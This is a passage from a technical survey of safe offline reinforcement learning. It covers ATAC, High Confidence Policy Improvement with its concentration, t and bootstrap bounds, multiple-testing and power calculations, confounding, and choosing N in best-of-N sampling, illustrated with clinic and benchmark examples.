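Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a well-chosen penalty by being pessimistic about a different quantity. Their method, ATAC, doesn't ask how bad the new policy could be. It asks how much worse than the behaviour policy it could be. For a policy π and a candidate value function f, define

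L(π, f) = average over the records of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action and f(s, π) is the average value of the actions that π would take in the same state. For each π, the algorithm picks the f that makes L as small as possible, plus β times a measure of how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions. It then chooses the π with the largest resulting L.

If π is the behaviour policy, the two terms in L cancel on average for every f, so imitation scores zero and the policy the algorithm chooses must score at least zero. For any other π, one of the available functions is the true value function of π. It fits the data perfectly, and with it L equals (1 − γ) times the true difference J(π) − J(π₀). Since the algorithm picks the most pessimistic function, the score of π is at most this value. A policy that scores at least zero is therefore at least as good as the behaviour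 policy.

This guarantee holds for every β ≥ 0, a property Cheng and colleagues call robust policy improvement. Methods that are pessimistic about the return itself have a comparable guarantee only for well-chosen settings, and choosing settings without trying the policy out is a hard problem in offline learning. At β = 0 the algorithm ignores the rewards and in effect imitates the behaviour policy. This is a safe starting point, and a user who can run a few live trials could then raise β gradually.

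The inequality has no slack, but it holds under strong conditions. The averages must be over unlimited data, and the algorithm must be able to represent both the behaviour policy and the true value function of every candidate policy. A user can't verify the last condition from the records, because it concerns the values of policies that nobody has run.

For finite data, Cheng and colleagues analyse a version of the algorithm that relies on an idealised optimiser and returns a random mixture of all the policies it produced. The version they run on benchmarks uses gradient steps to train two sets of networks at different speeds, with a modified loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues later extended the idea to baselines other than the behaviour policy by training a model of the environment against the learned policy. Their guarantee similarly depends on the model class containing the true environment,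 which no one can confirm from the records alone.

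## Safety tests on held-out data

The theorems for SPIBB and its relatives apply only to policies that one particular algorithm has produced. High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), an algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, is more flexible. It lets any method propose a policy, then tests that policy on data that weren't used to produce it. HCPI works with any number of states, and the policy can be a neural network, but most of the data are reserved for the test and can't be used for learning.

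### One candidate, one test

The user supplies a log of episodes, a threshold b that the new policy should reach, and a failure probability δ. The log has to include the probability with which the behaviour policy took each recorded action, because the test uses importance weighting. HCPI then does the following:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
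3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least b, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the baseline.

A bad candidate, one with J(π) < b, can pass only if its lower bound exceeds its true expected return. By the definition of a lower confidence bound, this happens for at most a fraction δ of test sets. The argument holds for any search method that doesn't use the test set.

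Using the same data to choose a policy and to test it can push the error rate above δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a doctoral thesis that covers the algorithm in more detail, reports error rates well above δ in preliminary experiments that used all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound, then returned it if that bound was at least b. Suppose there are two candidates, both bad, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck (δ = 0.05). The procedure fails if either one passes. This happens on 10% of datasets, or 2δ, if the two never pass on the same dataset, and on 9.75% if the tests are independent. A search through thousands of policies amounts to thousands of such tests, and it ends with a policy whose performance the data happen to overestimate.

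A policy with a high average return but a huge variance would fail the safety test, so the search on the training set has to take the test into account. For each policy it considers, HCPI predicts the lower bound that the test set will give, using the mean and spread of the weighted returns from the training set and the number of episodes in the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

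With few training episodes, this search tends to find policies that look excellent and then fail. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing each new policy with the initial one, in proportions α and 1 − α. At α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 can have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixed policy. They choose α by cross-validation within the training set. In Mountain Car, a simulation of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, the strictest version of HCPI needed 400 episodes to produce an improvement with this method and 900 without it. In the thesis's experiments, the restriction sometimes made the result slightly worse when data was plentiful.

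The thesis also renames the algorithm "safe policy improvement", because the old name wrongly implied that it guarantees an improvement with high confidence.

### Three lower bounds

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns wᵢGᵢ in the test set, where each return Gᵢ is scaled to between 0 and 1. HCPI can use any of three lower bounds on their true mean, J(π).

The most cautious is a concentration inequality from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Because a bound that allowed for the largest possible importance weight would usually be useless, the method caps each value at a constant c, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). As the Xᵢ are never negative, the cap can only lower their mean, and a lower bound for the capped mean is also one for J(π). With probability at least 1 − δ,

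J(π) ≥ Ȳ − s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ),

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values. The last term allows for large values that could occur but happen to be missing from the sample. A lower cap makes this term smaller but cuts more off the mean. HCPI chooses c on a twentieth of the test set and computes the bound on the rest, so the choice of c can't bias the result.

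Student's t-test gives a simpler bound,

J(π) ≥ X̄ − t × s / √n,

where X̄ and s now describe the uncapped values, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (1.649 for δ = 0.05 and n = 400).

The bootstrap uses resampling instead of a formula. It draws n values from the test set with replacement, computes their mean, repeats this 2,000 times and takes a low percentile of the means. Thomas and colleagues use a variant called BCa, which shifts the percentile to correct for bias and skew.

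High Confidence Policy Improvement calls HCPI "safe" only when it uses the concentration inequality. A safe algorithm may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with partly hidden states, whose rules don't change. The t bound also assumes that X̄ follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true for a finite sample. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the distribution it came from. Thomas and colleagues use "semi-safe" for an algorithm that falls short of this standard only because it relies on something reasonable but not strictly true, as these two bounds do.

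The t bound tends to be cautious because most samples miss the rare episodes with huge weights, so their means are too low. But the bound's error rate can still exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues argue that in a changing environment, assuming normality may be a minor error compared with assuming that nothing changes. They may be right, but all three bounds assume that nothing changes, so this is a reason to distrust all of them.

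*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this design to training language models, with a t bound as the main test and Hoeffding's inequality as the alternative. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the values have a known range.

### The same candidate under different bounds

Suppose a log has 500 episodes, 400 of them in the test set, and that b = 0.50 and δ = 0.05. On the training set, the candidate's weighted returns have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The predicted t bound is 0.60 − 1.649 × 0.8/20 = 0.534, which is above b, so HCPI predicts that the candidate will pass.

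On the test set the mean is 0.56, with the same standard deviation. A drop like this is normal, because the search chose the policy partly because it happened to do well on the training set. The t bound is now 0.56 − 0.066 = 0.494, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the algorithm returns "no solution found" even though the test mean is above the threshold. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the candidate would need about 480 test episodes to pass, or 600 episodes in all.

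For the concentration inequality, suppose c = 5 and the cap leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged. Since ln(2/0.05) = 3.689, the two parts of the margin at 400 episodes are 0.8 × √(7.378/400) = 0.109 and 35 × 3.689/1,197 = 0.108. The bound is about 0.34.

| Bound | Margin at n = 400 | Lower bound | Test episodes needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's t | 0.066 | 0.49 | about 480 |
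| Concentration inequality, c = 5 | 0.217 | 0.34 | about 2,550 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, range 0 to 5 | 0.306 | 0.25 | about 10,400 |

Without the last term of the concentration inequality, the test would need about 1,310 episodes, so roughly half of the requirement comes from allowing for large values that may be missing from the sample. With the episodes for choosing c and for training, the log has to contain about 3,400 in total. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it doesn't use the standard deviation and allows for values spread over the whole range.

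The choice of bound made a similar difference in Mountain Car. With 50 episodes, HCPI never changed the policy when it used the concentration inequality, while the thesis reports that the bootstrap version found improvements. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

### What the candidate has to beat

HCPI's guarantee is relative to the number b, not to the baseline policy. If the health authority requires 60% attendance, b = 0.60 is the right threshold. But a clinic that wants to improve on its current attendance has to estimate that attendance first, as Thomas and colleagues do in their experiments. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that the test then doesn't account for the uncertainty in the estimate.

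In the example above, suppose that b = 0.50 is the attendance rate among 400 other patients under the baseline, with a standard error of 0.025. The standard error of the candidate's mean is 0.04. The candidate passes if its estimate exceeds the baseline's by 0.066, and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is √(0.04² + 0.025²) = 0.047. A candidate that is very slightly worse than the baseline therefore has about an 8% chance of passing, not 5%. The guarantee still holds for a comparison with the number 0.50, but the clinic wanted a comparison with its baseline.

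One remedy is to bound each policy's performance. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) accept a candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Each bound may fail with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α.

Bounding the difference directly is usually more efficient. Sawarni and colleagues do this, as do Cho and colleagues, who study policies that treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff. Two such policies differ only for people whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, so everyone else contributes zero to the estimated difference and adds no noise.

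Suppose a coin toss decided whether each patient in the clinic's logged data got one text or none. The baseline policy texts everyone over 75 and the candidate texts everyone over 70, so they treat a tenth of the patients differently. If attendance is about 60% under either policy, the weighted outcomes for one policy have a standard deviation of 0.92, and the patient-by-patient differences between the two policies' weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.49. At a failure probability of 5%, the test with two bounds requires an estimated gain of 1.96 × (0.92 + 0.92)/√n, or about 3.6/√n. The test on the difference requires 1.645 × 0.49/√n, or about 0.81/√n. The clinic would therefore need about twenty times as many patients to certify the same gain with two bounds as with the test on the difference.

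### More than one candidate

Testing a single candidate avoids the problem of multiple comparisons, but it relies heavily on a small training set. The thesis argues that one candidate is enough, because correcting for several tests makes each one less efficient. Cho and colleagues disagree, arguing that when effects are small and outcomes noisy, a candidate chosen using a fifth of the data often fails, and the user learns nothing about the runners-up.

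The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Sawarni and colleagues use it for up to five candidates that differ in how readily they fall back on the baseline, and they return the first one that passes. With five candidates, each test has a failure probability of 1%, so the normal quantile rises from 1.645 to 2.326 and a candidate needs twice as much data to pass with the same mean and spread. In their simulations, a single candidate with no option of falling back did better with 500 records or fewer, and the set of five did better with 1,000 or more, which suggests that the better choice depends on the sample size.

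Cho and colleagues use the correlations between candidates to make the correction less conservative. Policies with cutoffs of 70 and 71 treat almost the same people, so their tests tend to succeed or fail together, and a joint bound can be tighter than Bonferroni's. Their test and the one by Sawarni and colleagues both rely on a normal approximation, which makes them semi-safe in the terms of Thomas and colleagues.

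*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) selects and tests policies on the whole dataset instead of splitting it. It adds random noise to the selection so that no single record can influence it much. This limits how much the selection can overfit the sample, and a wider margin in the test accounts for the overfitting that remains. On data from a company's text-message notifications, the method raised the rate of finding acceptable policies by up to 300%. It needs a finite list of policies fixed in advance. The version with a guarantee at every sample size performs worse than the version whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

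### Testing round after round

A clinic that adopts a new policy soon has new data and can run HCPI again. Thomas and colleagues call the repeated version Daedalus. In each round, Daedalus runs the accepted policy with the highest estimated return. It adds a fifth of the new episodes to the training set and the rest to the test set, then tests one new candidate. Whenever it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set.

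The failure probability δ applies to each round separately, so the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can increase with the number of rounds. The 2015 paper gave the limit on this chance as min(1, 2δ) for any number of rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it to min(1, kδ) for k rounds, which was already in the thesis. With δ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the corrected limit is 50%, whereas the original formula gives 10%. The figure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if the rounds were independent, but they share a training set, and the erratum leaves open whether the smaller figure still holds. Setting δ to 0.005 gives an overall limit of 5% over ten rounds, but requires about two and a half times as much test data in each round under the normal approximation.

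Thomas and colleagues also keep b fixed at the estimated return of the initial policy. If b is 0.50, a later round could replace a policy whose return is 0.80 with one whose return is 0.60 without violating the guarantee.

The experiments use a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. The set grows each round, which tightens the bounds, but the old test episodes are no longer fully independent of the new candidate. The first test determines which policy collects the next batch of data, that batch helps shape the second candidate, and the episodes from the first test are then reused to test that candidate. The thesis argues that the resulting bias is small, because most of the influence passes through a single yes-or-no result, and that the concentration inequality should be conservative enough to outweigh it. This argument is plausible, and the errors counted in simulation stayed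 far below 5%, but it isn't a proof. With the concentration inequality, Daedalus2 is provably safe only until it first changes the policy.

Working in rounds makes better use of the data. In Mountain Car, 200 episodes in a single batch led to a normalised return of about 0.6 with the t bound or the bootstrap, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Its later episodes came from better policies, so they were more informative about policies that are better still. But the procedure is no longer purely offline, since every new batch comes from a policy in live use.

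### Assumptions that can void the guarantee

A changing environment is the simplest way for the guarantee to fail. To handle this, Chandak and colleagues replace the average over past episodes with a forecast. They compute the weighted return of each past episode, fit a curve to these returns over time, and extend it to the future episode. The usual test corresponds to fitting a horizontal line. Their method assumes that performance follows a smooth trend and that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. It can't predict a sudden break, such as a vaccine scare.

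They first considered a weaker assumption, that the environment's rules change little between episodes, but the resulting bound is too loose. Suppose that γ = 0.95, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the next-state probabilities for each state and action change by at most 0.01 in total from one episode to the next. The expected return could still change by as much as 3.8 per episode, on a scale from −20 to 20.

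The test also depends on correct behaviour probabilities. Suppose the clinic texted patients with probability 0.5 in each of two weeks, but its analyst estimates 0.4. For a policy that always texts, each week's ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 instead of 2. Over two weeks, the estimated return is 56% too high. More test data would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong value.

If a test compares the candidate policy with a fixed number, a gap in the candidate's coverage is harmless because it leads to an underestimate of the candidate's value. But if the test is on the difference between two policies, a gap in the baseline's coverage makes the baseline look worse than it is, and the candidate may pass as a result.

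Hidden confounding, where something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome, is the hardest problem to detect. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are keen and attend 80% of the time, the other half attend 40% of the time, and phone calls make no difference to either group. The receptionist can tell who is keen, and phones 80% of the keen patients but only 20% of the others. In the log, 72% of the patients who got a call attended. Importance weighting therefore predicts 72% attendance if the clinic phones everyone, but the true figure is 60%.

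*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the fact that no amount of confounded data determines a policy's value. The data can support only a range of values, given a limit on how strong the confounding might be. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, compute worst-case bounds for the milder case in which the hidden factor affects only one of many decisions. In two simulated healthcare problems, their method overturned some conclusions that depended on there being no confounding and confirmed others. A clinic can avoid the problem by choosing whom to phone by coin toss during the trial, which also makes the behaviour probabilities known.

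### Approximate tests for deep offline methods

HCPI searches for a candidate policy that is likely to pass its safety test. Deep offline methods don't, and the policies they produce can be far from the behaviour policy. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) and *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) examine whether a safety test still works for such policies. In each round, their procedure obtains new episodes, adds some to the training data, continues to train the policy, and tests it on the remaining new episodes. It stops when a bootstrap lower bound on the policy's return exceeds the average return in the log. For a 95% bound, it takes the 100th lowest of 2,000 resampled estimates.

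Both papers use three estimators: a form of importance weighting, a learned model of the environment, and a "doubly robust" combination of the two. Each round in Mountain Car supplied 300 episodes, of which 280 were used for the test. Importance weighting never detected a learned policy's improvement over the behaviour policy, while the other two estimators detected it by the fourth round for one of the learning methods. But a learned model can have errors that don't average out with more data, and resampling the episodes doesn't reveal them.

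The error rate of such a test is only approximately δ. Abdelwahed and colleagues write at one point that their lower bounds are guaranteed to exceed the true value at most 5% of the time, but they also explain that the bootstrap has no finite-sample guarantee, and a few of their measured error rates were slightly above 5%. They don't know the behaviour policy, so they estimate its probabilities from the test data. The threshold is also an estimate, and the test doesn't account for its error.

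Fresh test data in each round keep one round's result from influencing the next test, but the procedure still has up to ten chances to pass a bad policy. Abdelwahed and colleagues say the 5% should apply only to the last round, but this doesn't help, because the last round is the one in which a policy passed. Even if every test had an error rate of exactly 5%, the upper bound on the whole procedure's error rate would be kδ, or 50% for ten rounds.

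They also applied the procedure to the hospital records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This dataset was too small to divide among the rounds, so they tested the policy twenty times on the same 30% of the patients. They acknowledge the multiple-testing problem in a footnote. Of the three lower bounds, only the doubly robust one eventually rose above the clinicians' average return. With twenty tests at 5% each, kδ reaches 100%, so the formula no longer limits the chance of a false pass.

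## What passing or failing a safety test says about improvement

Passing the safety test of Thomas and colleagues supports the claim that J(π) ≥ b, where b is a threshold the user chooses. Whether that amounts to an improvement depends on how b compares with the baseline.

Suppose the clinic knows that its baseline has an expected return of exactly 0.50, and it tests a candidate whose true expected return, unknown to the clinic, is 0.56. As in the earlier example, the test set has 400 episodes, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.8, and δ = 0.05.

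| Threshold b | What a pass certifies | Chance that this candidate passes | Test episodes for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 | A loss of at most 0.03 | 73% | 490 |
| 0.50 | No loss | 44% | 1,100 |
| 0.53 | A gain of at least 0.03 | 19% | 4,400 |

Galesloot and colleagues allow the slack ζ to be any real number, so their definition of safe policy improvement covers all three rows, with ζ = 0.03, 0 and −0.03.

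A threshold below the baseline also makes it easier for policies worse than the baseline to pass. A policy with an expected return of 0.49 passes at b = 0.47 about 13% of the time with 400 test episodes, and about 80% of the time with 10,000. These passes are correct, since 0.49 is above 0.47, but a clinic would be wrong to take any of them for an improvement, because the policy is still worse than the baseline.

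The lower bound can be more informative than the verdict. If the test mean were 0.60, the bound would be 0.60 − 0.066 = 0.534. The clinic could then claim with 95% confidence a gain of at least 0.034, even if it had set the threshold at 0.47.

### A fail is not evidence of harm

The 44% in the table is the test's power against a true gain of 0.06. The margin is again 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.066, so the candidate passes if its test mean is at least 0.566. Its test means centre on 0.56, which is just short of that, so it fails more often than it passes. In general,

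power = Φ( gain × √n / s − 1.645 ),

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns, n is the number of test episodes, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 80% power, the expression in brackets has to equal 0.842, which gives

n = ( 2.487 × s / gain )².

This is about 1,100 test episodes for a gain of 0.06, or 1,375 episodes in total if a fifth of the log is used for training. Halving the gain quadruples the number of test episodes needed, so a gain of 0.01 would take about 40,000.

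These figures assume that the baseline value is known. If the clinic has to estimate it from 400 other patients, with a standard error of 0.025 as before, a test that accounts for the uncertainty in this estimate has a power of only 35%.

At b = 0.50 and 400 episodes, a candidate that is better than the baseline by 0.06 fails 56% of the time, one that exactly equals it fails 95% of the time, and one that is worse by 0.06 fails 99.9% of the time. The clinic therefore learns almost nothing from a fail about whether the candidate is harmless or harmful. A fail is slight evidence against a gain of 0.06, and stronger evidence in a larger test. With 1,100 episodes, a candidate with that gain would fail only 20% of the time, so after a fail the clinic could reasonably start to doubt that the gain is that large.

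To show harm, the clinic would need an upper confidence bound below 0.50. In the earlier example, where the candidate failed with a test mean of 0.56, the upper bound is about 0.63. The estimate was above 0.50, but the clinic had too little data to rule out a small loss.

A clinic in this position may want to collect another 400 episodes and test again. Thomas gives a limit of kδ on the chance of accepting a worse policy in k tests, so a second test raises the limit from 5% to 10%. The better candidate has a 69% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. A single test on all 800 episodes would have given it a 68% chance and kept the limit at 5%, so it is better to do the power calculation before testing.

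Even if every candidate fails, a better policy may exist. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani and colleagues distinguish testing whether any policy improves on treating everyone alike from finding such a policy. Finding one also shows that one exists, so testing can't require more data than finding. They prove that testing can require less, but only compared with search methods that satisfy a monotonicity condition. If a clinic's data indicated that such a policy exists but weren't enough to find it, the clinic would have a good reason to run a larger trial.

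### When half of the accepted policies are worse

As with the clinic's 1,000 simulated datasets, δ doesn't limit the share of worse policies among those that pass, because that share also depends on how many of the candidates were better to begin with.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate policies once each, using a separate set of 400 episodes for each policy. Of these, 900 are just below the baseline and 100 are better by 0.06. About 5% of the 900 pass (45 policies), as do about 44% of the 100 (44 policies), so about half of the 89 accepted policies are worse than the baseline. Every test's guarantee still holds, and the harm rate is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%.

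If q is the share of candidates that are better, and the rest are just below the baseline, the share of accepted policies that are worse is

(1 − q)δ / [ (1 − q)δ + q × power ].

When q is zero, every accepted policy is worse, however small δ is. In the example, cutting δ to 0.01 reduces the number of worse policies that pass to 9, but it also reduces the number of better ones to about 20, so 31% of the accepted policies are still worse. With δ = 0.05 and 1,100 test episodes per policy, 36% of the accepted policies are worse. With δ = 0.01 and 1,100 episodes per policy, the share falls to 14%.

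The result depends heavily on the 900 being so close to the baseline, since clearly worse candidates pass much less often:

| How far the 900 are below the baseline | Share that pass | Number that pass | Worse policies among all accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nothing | 5% | 45 | 51% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 14 | 25% |
| 0.06 | 0.08% | 0.7 | 2% |

The harmful policies most likely to pass the test are thus the ones that do the least damage. In the first row, the company still gains 0.03 on average for each policy it accepts. But it would be wrong about half of the improvements it announced, and it may have paid to deploy them all.

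It also couldn't identify the real improvements from their test results. A candidate needs an estimated gain of at least 0.066 to pass. Among candidates that pass, those with a true gain of 0.06 have an average estimated gain of 0.096, and those with no true gain average 0.083.

This is a form of the *winner's curse*, which Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) describe for policy learning in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. Choosing the policy with the best estimate favors policies whose value is overestimated. Held-out data remove that bias, but a company that reports only the candidates that passed is also selecting on the test results, so the reported gains are again too high.

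### Raising the power at the same δ

According to the power formula, more data, a larger gain, or less noise would each produce more passes without loosening the test. Most recent methods try to reduce the noise, either by proposing candidates that are easier to test or by using better estimators.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin choose the candidate policy with the later test in mind. Their baseline is the policy that produced the data. They compare possible policies by expected gain and expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error, and identify those with the best trade-offs between the two.

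Suppose the clinic's baseline is a coin toss that decides who gets a text. Half the patients are new, and a text raises their attendance from 50% to 70%. The other half are regulars, and a text raises their attendance only from 59% to 61%.

| Candidate | True gain over the coin toss | Test patients for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text everyone | 5.5 points | 1,220 |
| Text all new patients, and regulars 55% of the time | 5.05 points | 720 |
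| Text all new patients, and keep the coin toss for regulars | 5.0 points | 730 |

Texting the regulars adds half a point to the gain but accounts for half of the variance, because reweighting their outcomes adds as much noise as reweighting the new patients' outcomes. The policy in the second row has the highest z-score. It fits a general result that Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin prove, that the most detectable policy stays near the old one and departs from it most where the effect is large and the outcomes vary little. Increasing the expected return beyond that policy's lowers the z-score.

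They also give a formula for the highest z-score that any policy can reach, which allows a power calculation before a candidate policy exists. With 300 test patients, even the policy in the second row would pass only 48% of the time, so the clinic would know that its test set was too small whichever policy it tested. However, the calculation needs effect estimates, which come from the same limited training data as the candidate.

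Policy Learning with Abstention, the method of Sawarni and colleagues, produces candidates like the one in the third row. It works as follows:

1. On one half of the training data, it finds the policy with the highest estimated return, and collects all policies whose estimates are nearly as high.
2. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains for every person on whom it disagrees with the top policy.
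3. On the other half, it picks the abstaining policy with the highest estimated return. An abstention counts as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p.
4. It fills in the baseline's decision wherever the chosen policy abstains, and tests the result on held-out data.

With a bonus of p = 0.05, abstaining is worthwhile for people whose outcomes differ by less than 0.10 between the two treatments. The five candidates that Sawarni and colleagues test come from bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, in that order. Candidates that abstain more can gain less, but their gains are easier to detect.

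In their simulations, each person has five random features, and the treatment helps about half of the people and harms the rest. Sample sizes run from 200 to 5,000, with δ = 0.05. The main text reports 100 repetitions per setting, but the appendix reports 500. They compare the method with two versions of HCPI and with a simpler rule, which picks the policy with the highest estimated return and runs a single test on it.

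Their method's harm rate was at most 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions. With 1,000 or more records, it also had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain among accepted policies, though they show these rates only as curves. They don't explain why the simpler rule did better with 500 records or fewer, but a likely reason is that their method splits a small training set in two and then must pass the stricter Bonferroni test.

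CSPI-MT, Cho and colleagues' method for cutoff policies, uses a fifth of the data to estimate each cutoff's chance of passing the later test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds others with larger estimated gains as long as they are all predicted to pass together. CSPI, a variant without multiple testing, tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated chance of passing.

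Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each error level, on two artificial problems and on data from a French trial with 33,797 unemployed people. The trial compared private and public job counselling by whether a person had found work within six months. At an error level of 5%, both CSPI and CSPI-MT passed more than twice as often as HCPI's t-test on the artificial problems, and about 50% more often on the French data.

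This advantage comes mostly from a doubly robust estimator, which predicts each outcome and removes the variation that the predictions explain. Testing several cutoffs can't account for most of it, because CSPI tests only one. On the artificial problems, the prediction model had exactly the right form. This is rarely true in practice, so the 50% is probably a better guide to what a user can expect. Testing several cutoffs helped most on a problem where the treatment had no effect on most people.

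The version of HCPI with a finite-sample guarantee never passed in these experiments, even though at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline. But Cho and colleagues replaced HCPI's concentration inequality with Hoeffding's, which is usually looser, so this comparison is weak evidence about the original algorithm. On the French data, the margin is almost 10 percentage points of re-employment, more than most changes to a counselling programme could achieve.

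In another simulation, the treatment harmed everyone slightly and the baseline treated no one. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and HCPI kept their error rates within the chosen level. But q is zero here, so every policy they accepted was worse than the baseline.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), on systems that coordinate several AI agents, gains power by computing two lower bounds for each candidate and using the larger one. One bound uses exact importance weights, and the other uses simplified weights and allows for the error this introduces. The larger bound is valid as long as the probability that either bound fails is at most δ.

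### How many answers to sample

In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to each question, and a separate scoring model picks the one to show the user. Choosing N is a simple case of safe selection in which the candidate policies differ only in that number and the baseline is N = 1. A larger N helps if the scores track answer quality, but it also gives the scoring model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. The average score keeps rising with N, so we can't use it to tell when quality has begun to fall.

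Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, choose N from a log with one answer per question and a record of whether each answer was correct. Importance weighting normally requires the probability of each answer under both policies, which companies that sell access to a model often don't disclose. Schweisthal and colleagues get around this by drawing extra answers and ranking the logged one among them. If a share F of the model's answers to a question score lower than the logged answer, and there are no ties, its weight is

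w = N × F^(N − 1).

For N = 256, an answer that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, while one that outscores 95% has a weight of about 0.0005. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the few questions whose logged answer scored near the very top.

The experiment compares two ways to choose N from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. One picks the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The other computes a lower bound on the gain over N = 1 for each larger N and picks the N with the largest bound, or stays at N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Because the same data are used to choose N and to test it, all eight bounds have to hold at once. To make the margin wide enough, the method multiplies each question's deviation from the average gain by random noise and records the largest standardised error across the eight values of N. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the 95th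 percentile of those errors.

The experiments use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 3,973 logged questions and 1,319 others for measuring the true gain. They use three language models and two scoring models, OASST and Skywork. Each setting has 100 repetitions. The table gives the average gain over N = 1 in percentage points of accuracy, with the harm rate in brackets.

| Language model and scorer | Estimator | Highest estimate | Largest lower bound |
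| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | Doubly robust | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | Importance weighting | −0.84 (77%) | 0.00 (1%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | Doubly robust | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | Importance weighting | −0.03 (44%) | +0.01 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | Doubly robust | +22.91 (0%) | +20.57 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | Importance weighting | +21.86 (0%) | +16.17 (0%) |
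| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | Doubly robust | +2.91 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | Importance weighting | +2.57 (0%) | +0.38 (0%) |

For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST scorer, N = 1 is the best choice, so every other choice counts as harm. Always using N = 256 loses 1.5 points. Picking the highest estimate leads to harm in about three quarters of the repetitions, because at least one of the eight noisy alternatives usually looks better than the baseline by chance. The lower bound prevents most of these mistakes, but with the doubly robust estimator, which Schweisthal and colleagues recommend, the harm rate is still 14%, well above the intended 5%.

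Their no-harm theorem allows for this. It states that the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline with probability at least

1 − α − o(1),

where α plays the part of δ and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as the number of logged questions grows. The term appears because the proof relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the estimated gains normally distributed only in the limit, and because the simulated margin is also exact only in the limit. The theorem doesn't say how large the term is for any given log. It also holds N fixed while the number of questions grows, so it offers little reassurance when N is large and the log is not.

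At N = 256, the 3,973 weighted questions carry about as much information as 25 unweighted ones, too few for a normal approximation to be reliable. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, the doubly robust estimator's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 85% of the time. When Schweisthal and colleagues added N = 512 to the list, the equivalent number of unweighted questions fell to about 10, and the harm rate rose from 14% to 33%.

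Importance weighting kept the harm rate at 1% even then. The difference probably comes from how each estimator is affected when the log lacks a heavily weighted answer. Importance weighting adds up correct answers, so a missing one usually makes a large N look worse than it is. The doubly robust estimator adds up its prediction errors. If the log lacks the few high-scoring answers that are wrong, overly optimistic predictions go uncorrected and the measured spread is also too small.

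However, the lower harm rate comes with much less power. With the Skywork scorer, a larger N improved accuracy for all three language models, and no method caused harm. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using N = 256 gained 3.11 points. The lower-bound rule gained 2.23 points with the doubly robust estimator but only 0.38 with importance weighting.

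## Tests that limit harm instead of comparing returns

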